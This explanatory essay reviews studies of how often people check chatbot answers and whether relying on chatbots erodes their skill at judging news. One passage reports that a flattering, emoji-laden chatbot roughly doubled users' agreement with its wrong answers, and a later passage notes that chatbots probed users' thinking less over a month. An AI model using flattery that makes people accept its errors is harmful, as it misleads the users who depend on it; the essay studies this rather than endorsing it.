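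These figures are self-reported, and they depend on how often someone must click on a chatbot's sources to count as checking them. Leibniz-HBI's *News Consumption through Social Media Is Increasing* reports that the most common answer in Germany was that people click on them only sometimes (38%).

Lieb describes the Google searches of 900 US adults who let the Pew Research Center track their browsing. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one, and they hardly ever clicked on a source cited in the summary. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* gives the same percentages, evidently from the same data, and adds that people ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without one. It counted clicks on only the first three sources cited in each summary, so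 it may have missed a few.

People clicked on a cited source in 1% of the visits Pew tracked, but that doesn't necessarily mean survey respondents exaggerated how often they click. Pew's data cover searches of every kind, including many that need no verifying. Someone who opens a source for one answer in ten, whenever the subject matters to them, might honestly say that they "often" click through. To find out how often people open the sources behind a chatbot's verdict on a doubtful claim, researchers would need to track chatbot use in the same way, counting only requests for verification.

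### Who checks an answer

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded what people did when a chatbot gave them an answer that might be wrong. Their 199 participants each answered six multiple-choice trivia questions, and for each question they saw an answer with links from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. The chatbot's answer was wrong for three of the six questions, chosen at random for each person. For example, on the question of which single man-eating animal has killed the most people, the chatbot gave either the correct answer, a tigress that hunted in Nepal and India in the nineteenth century, or a wrong one, the Anopheles mosquito.

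Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, press a button that opened Google results without an AI summary, or use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

Whether people checked depended far more on the person than on the question. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions, 63 for none, and only 54 for some. Yet when the researchers asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking only under certain conditions. People may believe they check when something sounds wrong but mostly follow a habit in practice.

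Participants were no more likely to check wrong answers than right ones. The researchers had given both kinds the same structure and made sure that the links worked, so participants had little reason to be suspicious. Wrong answers from real assistants also often look as good as right ones, so people who check only when something sounds wrong will miss many errors.

People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open other sources and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. One participant who uses ChatGPT all day admitted to trusting it "kind of blindly". Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the six questions, although they treat it as an attitude people brought with them. Anyone who had looked everything up would have found that half the answers were wrong, and so might have reported less trust. Some of the trust must have existed beforehand, since it was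 higher among regular chatbot users, but the study would have had to measure it at the start to show how much.

Trusting the chatbot made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out over the whole experiment. Outside the experiment, chatbots are usually right more than half the time, so trusting them probably helps on average. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones.

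Knowing more about AI helped people when the chatbot was wrong, although it didn't make them more likely to check its answers. They may have been better at judging what they found when they did check.

### Friendly answers and second opinions

Half the participants saw a warm version of the chatbot, which gave the same answers but opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis and emotional words. Warmth didn't change how often people checked, but it roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with a wrong answer. A person with a 40% chance of agreeing with the neutral chatbot's mistake would have about a 57% chance of agreeing with the warm one's.

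Warmth raised agreement with right answers almost as much as with wrong ones, though the increase for right answers narrowly missed statistical significance. So a friendly tone probably makes people more likely to agree in general, and there is little reason to think it works especially well on mistakes. It also had no detectable effect on how many questions people got right when the chatbot was wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so people who rejected the chatbot's mistake could still choose another wrong answer.

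People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, while those who opened more ordinary websites were not. Yazan and colleagues conclude that checking one AI against another can be a good strategy. However, they also found that although people who generally used more AI sources did better than others, individuals did no better on the questions for which they used more of them. This could be a selection effect, with people who seek a second AI opinion simply being better at this sort of task.

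The questions also put web search at a disadvantage. The researchers chose questions on which sources conflict, and took the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading search results, so someone who checked a wrong answer on Google could easily find pages that supported it. Reliable pages are much easier to find for a claim like the one about MMR.

Other experiments that Yazan and colleagues cite suggest that having an AI assistant can make people check less, even when search is available. Kim and colleagues (2024) gave people medical questions and let them look things up. Those with access to an AI looked things up less often and gave less accurate answers than those without it. Si and colleagues (2024) found that people checked claims faster with ChatGPT's explanations than with Wikipedia passages, and about as accurately overall, but less accurately when ChatGPT was wrong.

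People in the trivia experiment probably checked more than they would at home. They had a search button in front of them and had agreed to install software that tracked their browsing, a requirement that put most people off taking part. They also had no stake in the answers, whereas someone who hopes a rumour about a politician is true has less reason to look for evidence against it.

### A month of judging news with a chatbot

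Opening sources also gives people practice at judging claims, so those who stop might become worse at it without help. The MIT Media Lab study by Rani and colleagues tested for this over four weeks.

The 67 participants, from the US and the UK, did three sessions two weeks apart. In each, they saw four news headlines with pictures, two real and two made with AI, and said which were real. They then discussed each item with a chatbot for up to nine rounds and judged it again. The chatbot was based on GPT-4o and could search Google and examine the picture. Finally, the participants judged four new items alone.

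Talking to the chatbot raised people's accuracy on the items they discussed by an average of 21 percentage points. People who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and those who started with the right answer kept it in 99%.

Without the chatbot, they did worse in the last session than in the first.

| Accuracy without help | Change from first session to last |
|---|---|
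| At the start of the session | −6.8 points (could be chance) |
| Just after using the chatbot | −15.3 points |
| Just after using the chatbot, fake items only | About −26 points |
| Just after using the chatbot, real items only | About −3 points (could be chance) |

The widely quoted 15% drop in accuracy is the one measured just after people had used the chatbot. It came almost entirely from people taking fake items to be real. Accuracy on the real items stayed about the same, so people weren't just becoming more likely to answer "real", which should have raised it.

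A lasting loss of skill should also show up at the start of a session, after people had gone two weeks without the study's chatbot. Accuracy fell there, but the plausible range for the change runs from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7. Rani and colleagues say these results show little learning, and suggest that dependence or tiredness within a session explains at least part of the larger drop.

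The drop after using the chatbot was 8.5 points larger than the drop at the start of the session, but the paper's margins of error imply a plausible range of roughly −4 to 21 points for that difference. The study therefore can't show that using the chatbot just beforehand made the decline worse.

### Other explanations for the drop

Nobody in the study did the same tasks without the chatbot, as Rani and colleagues acknowledge, so there is no way to tell whether the chatbot caused the decline. People may try less hard when they take a 40-minute paid survey for the third time. The final items also came after four conversations, when participants were most tired. Spotting a fake picture takes effort, and a person who stops looking for odd shadows and misshapen hands will miss fakes first.

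The items may also have differed in difficulty. The researchers spread 49 of them over the three sessions, and their statistical model adjusted for differences between people but not between items. If each session used different items, it would have had about 16, about eight of them fake. A few unusually convincing fakes in the last session could then look like a loss of skill.

The sample is also small. The last measurement has at most 268 answers, from 67 people judging four new items each, and only half of those answers are about fakes. A drop of 15.3 points is about 41 answers.

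Of the 105 people recruited, 28 left before the end and the researchers excluded another 10 for failing attention checks. The analysis compares the same 67 people at each point, so the drop can't come from better participants leaving. The people who stayed may still differ from the public in how they respond to a chatbot.

The chatbot's design probably matters more. The researchers adapted its instructions from the experiments on conspiracy theories described earlier, so it was designed to persuade people of the right answer rather than to teach them. They also removed in advance the six items it got wrong. The chatbot was therefore right about every remaining item, which gave participants a good reason to rely on it and no practice at catching its mistakes.

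Participants' written comments afterwards show how this could lead to dependence. One said that the chatbot had stressed checking several sources but "did this for me, so I was fairly passive". The researchers sorted participants into five groups by how their comments changed, and classed 21% as becoming dependent. The groups are loosely defined, though, since the paper uses one participant's remark to illustrate both growing dependence and growing scepticism.

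Another 27% became more convinced over the month that they were learning from the chatbot. The whole group's accuracy didn't improve in that time, so people are poor judges of whether they are learning.

Research in medicine offers some support. Rani and colleagues cite a study in which doctors who had used AI to detect cancer became worse at detecting it without the AI. Doctors have years of training and strong reasons to keep trying, so boredom is a less likely explanation for them than for people taking a survey. But reading a medical image isn't much like judging a claim in the news.

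Deciding whether a picture came from an AI image generator is also quite different from pasting a rumour into a chatbot. Only about one in 20 requests to Grok is about whether an image or video is authentic, though the true share is probably higher. Someone who got worse at spotting fake photographs might still be just as good at recognising that a headline overstates a study.

The study is good evidence that being told the right answer a dozen times doesn't teach people to find it themselves, but weak evidence that asking a chatbot makes them worse at it.

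### Chatbots that ask questions

A chatbot could instead help people reach the verdict themselves. For the MMR claim, it might ask who carried out the research, how many children they studied and whether anyone has repeated the result. The user could then ask the same questions about the next claim.

MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* recommends that chatbots guide people's reasoning. It reports that people did better on their own after conversations of this kind, and tended to do worse after ones in which the chatbot gave away the answer at once or mainly presented facts.

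This comes from an exploratory analysis of the same 67 people's conversations. Rani and colleagues had an AI model label each conversation for 21 strategies, then checked which were linked to accuracy on fake items. Guiding questions had a correlation of 0.29 with accuracy after using the chatbot, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. That result was barely statistically significant, and testing 21 strategies would produce about one such result by chance. The chatbot asked guiding questions in 40 of the 48 cases analysed, which left only eight for comparison.

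Cause and effect could also run the other way, because the researchers didn't randomize when the chatbot asked questions. People who reason well may give replies that lead to more guiding questions. In fact, guiding questions had a stronger link (0.46) with accuracy at the start of sessions, before that day's conversation.

The general idea has better support than this particular result. Rani and colleagues cite research in which lessons on common reasoning errors made people better at detecting fake news, and asking people to stop and think lowered their belief in false headlines. If short lessons can work, a chatbot should be able to give them.

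Whether people would want such a chatbot is less clear. During the conversations, accuracy was slightly lower when the chatbot asked guiding questions, though that could be due to chance. These questions also take time, and speed is one of the main reasons people use chatbots for news. Somebody who wants to know whether a storm warning is real shouldn't have to work through a lesson first. The chatbot could give its verdict straight away and then point out one sign the user could have spotted, but researchers would have to test whether anyone learns from that.

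Chatbots also seem to question users less over time. In the MIT study, the share of the chatbot's messages that probed the user's thinking fell from 36% in the first session to about 25% in the second. The share of users' messages that agreed with the chatbot rose from 21% to 28% over the month. These figures are rough because they come from a keyword count. A company that wants its assistant to teach would need to check that it keeps questioning users.

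### How to find out whether skill declines

A convincing study would randomly assign people to four groups for at least six months. One group would check claims with an ordinary assistant, another with an assistant that asks questions, and a third with a search engine. The fourth would judge the same claims without help, to show how much people change just from repeating the task.

The search group matters because using search could also weaken people's skill at checking claims. People who google every doubtful claim also get help, but they have to choose between pages and weigh them, which may keep them in practice. If their skill declined as much as the assistant group's, the problem would be getting help of any kind.

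Each participant would take a test without help at the start, every month, and again a month after giving up the tool, since some skills come back once people have to use them. The tests should take place days after any use of the tool, so that tiredness doesn't affect the scores. They should include written claims as well as pictures, and half of the items should be true. Every item should appear equally often in the early and late tests, so that a harder set of items isn't mistaken for a loss of skill.

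Longer tests would also make the study much cheaper by reducing the number of participants needed. If people get about 70% of items right, detecting a five-percentage-point difference between two groups would take nearly 700 people per group with four items per test, as in the MIT study, but only about 150 with 20 items. A study with four groups of 150 would need to recruit around 900 people if a third dropped out.

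Even a study that can detect a five-point loss may be too coarse. Suppose someone asks an assistant about one doubtful claim in 20 and judges the other 19 alone. If the assistant makes them 21 points more accurate on the claim they ask about, a loss of 1.1 points on each of the others cancels out the gain. The claims people ask about probably matter more to them than the rest, so the break-even loss is likely to be higher. But to detect a loss as small as one point with tests of 20 items, each group would need about 3,700 people. A university would struggle to recruit that many for six months, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could do it easily.
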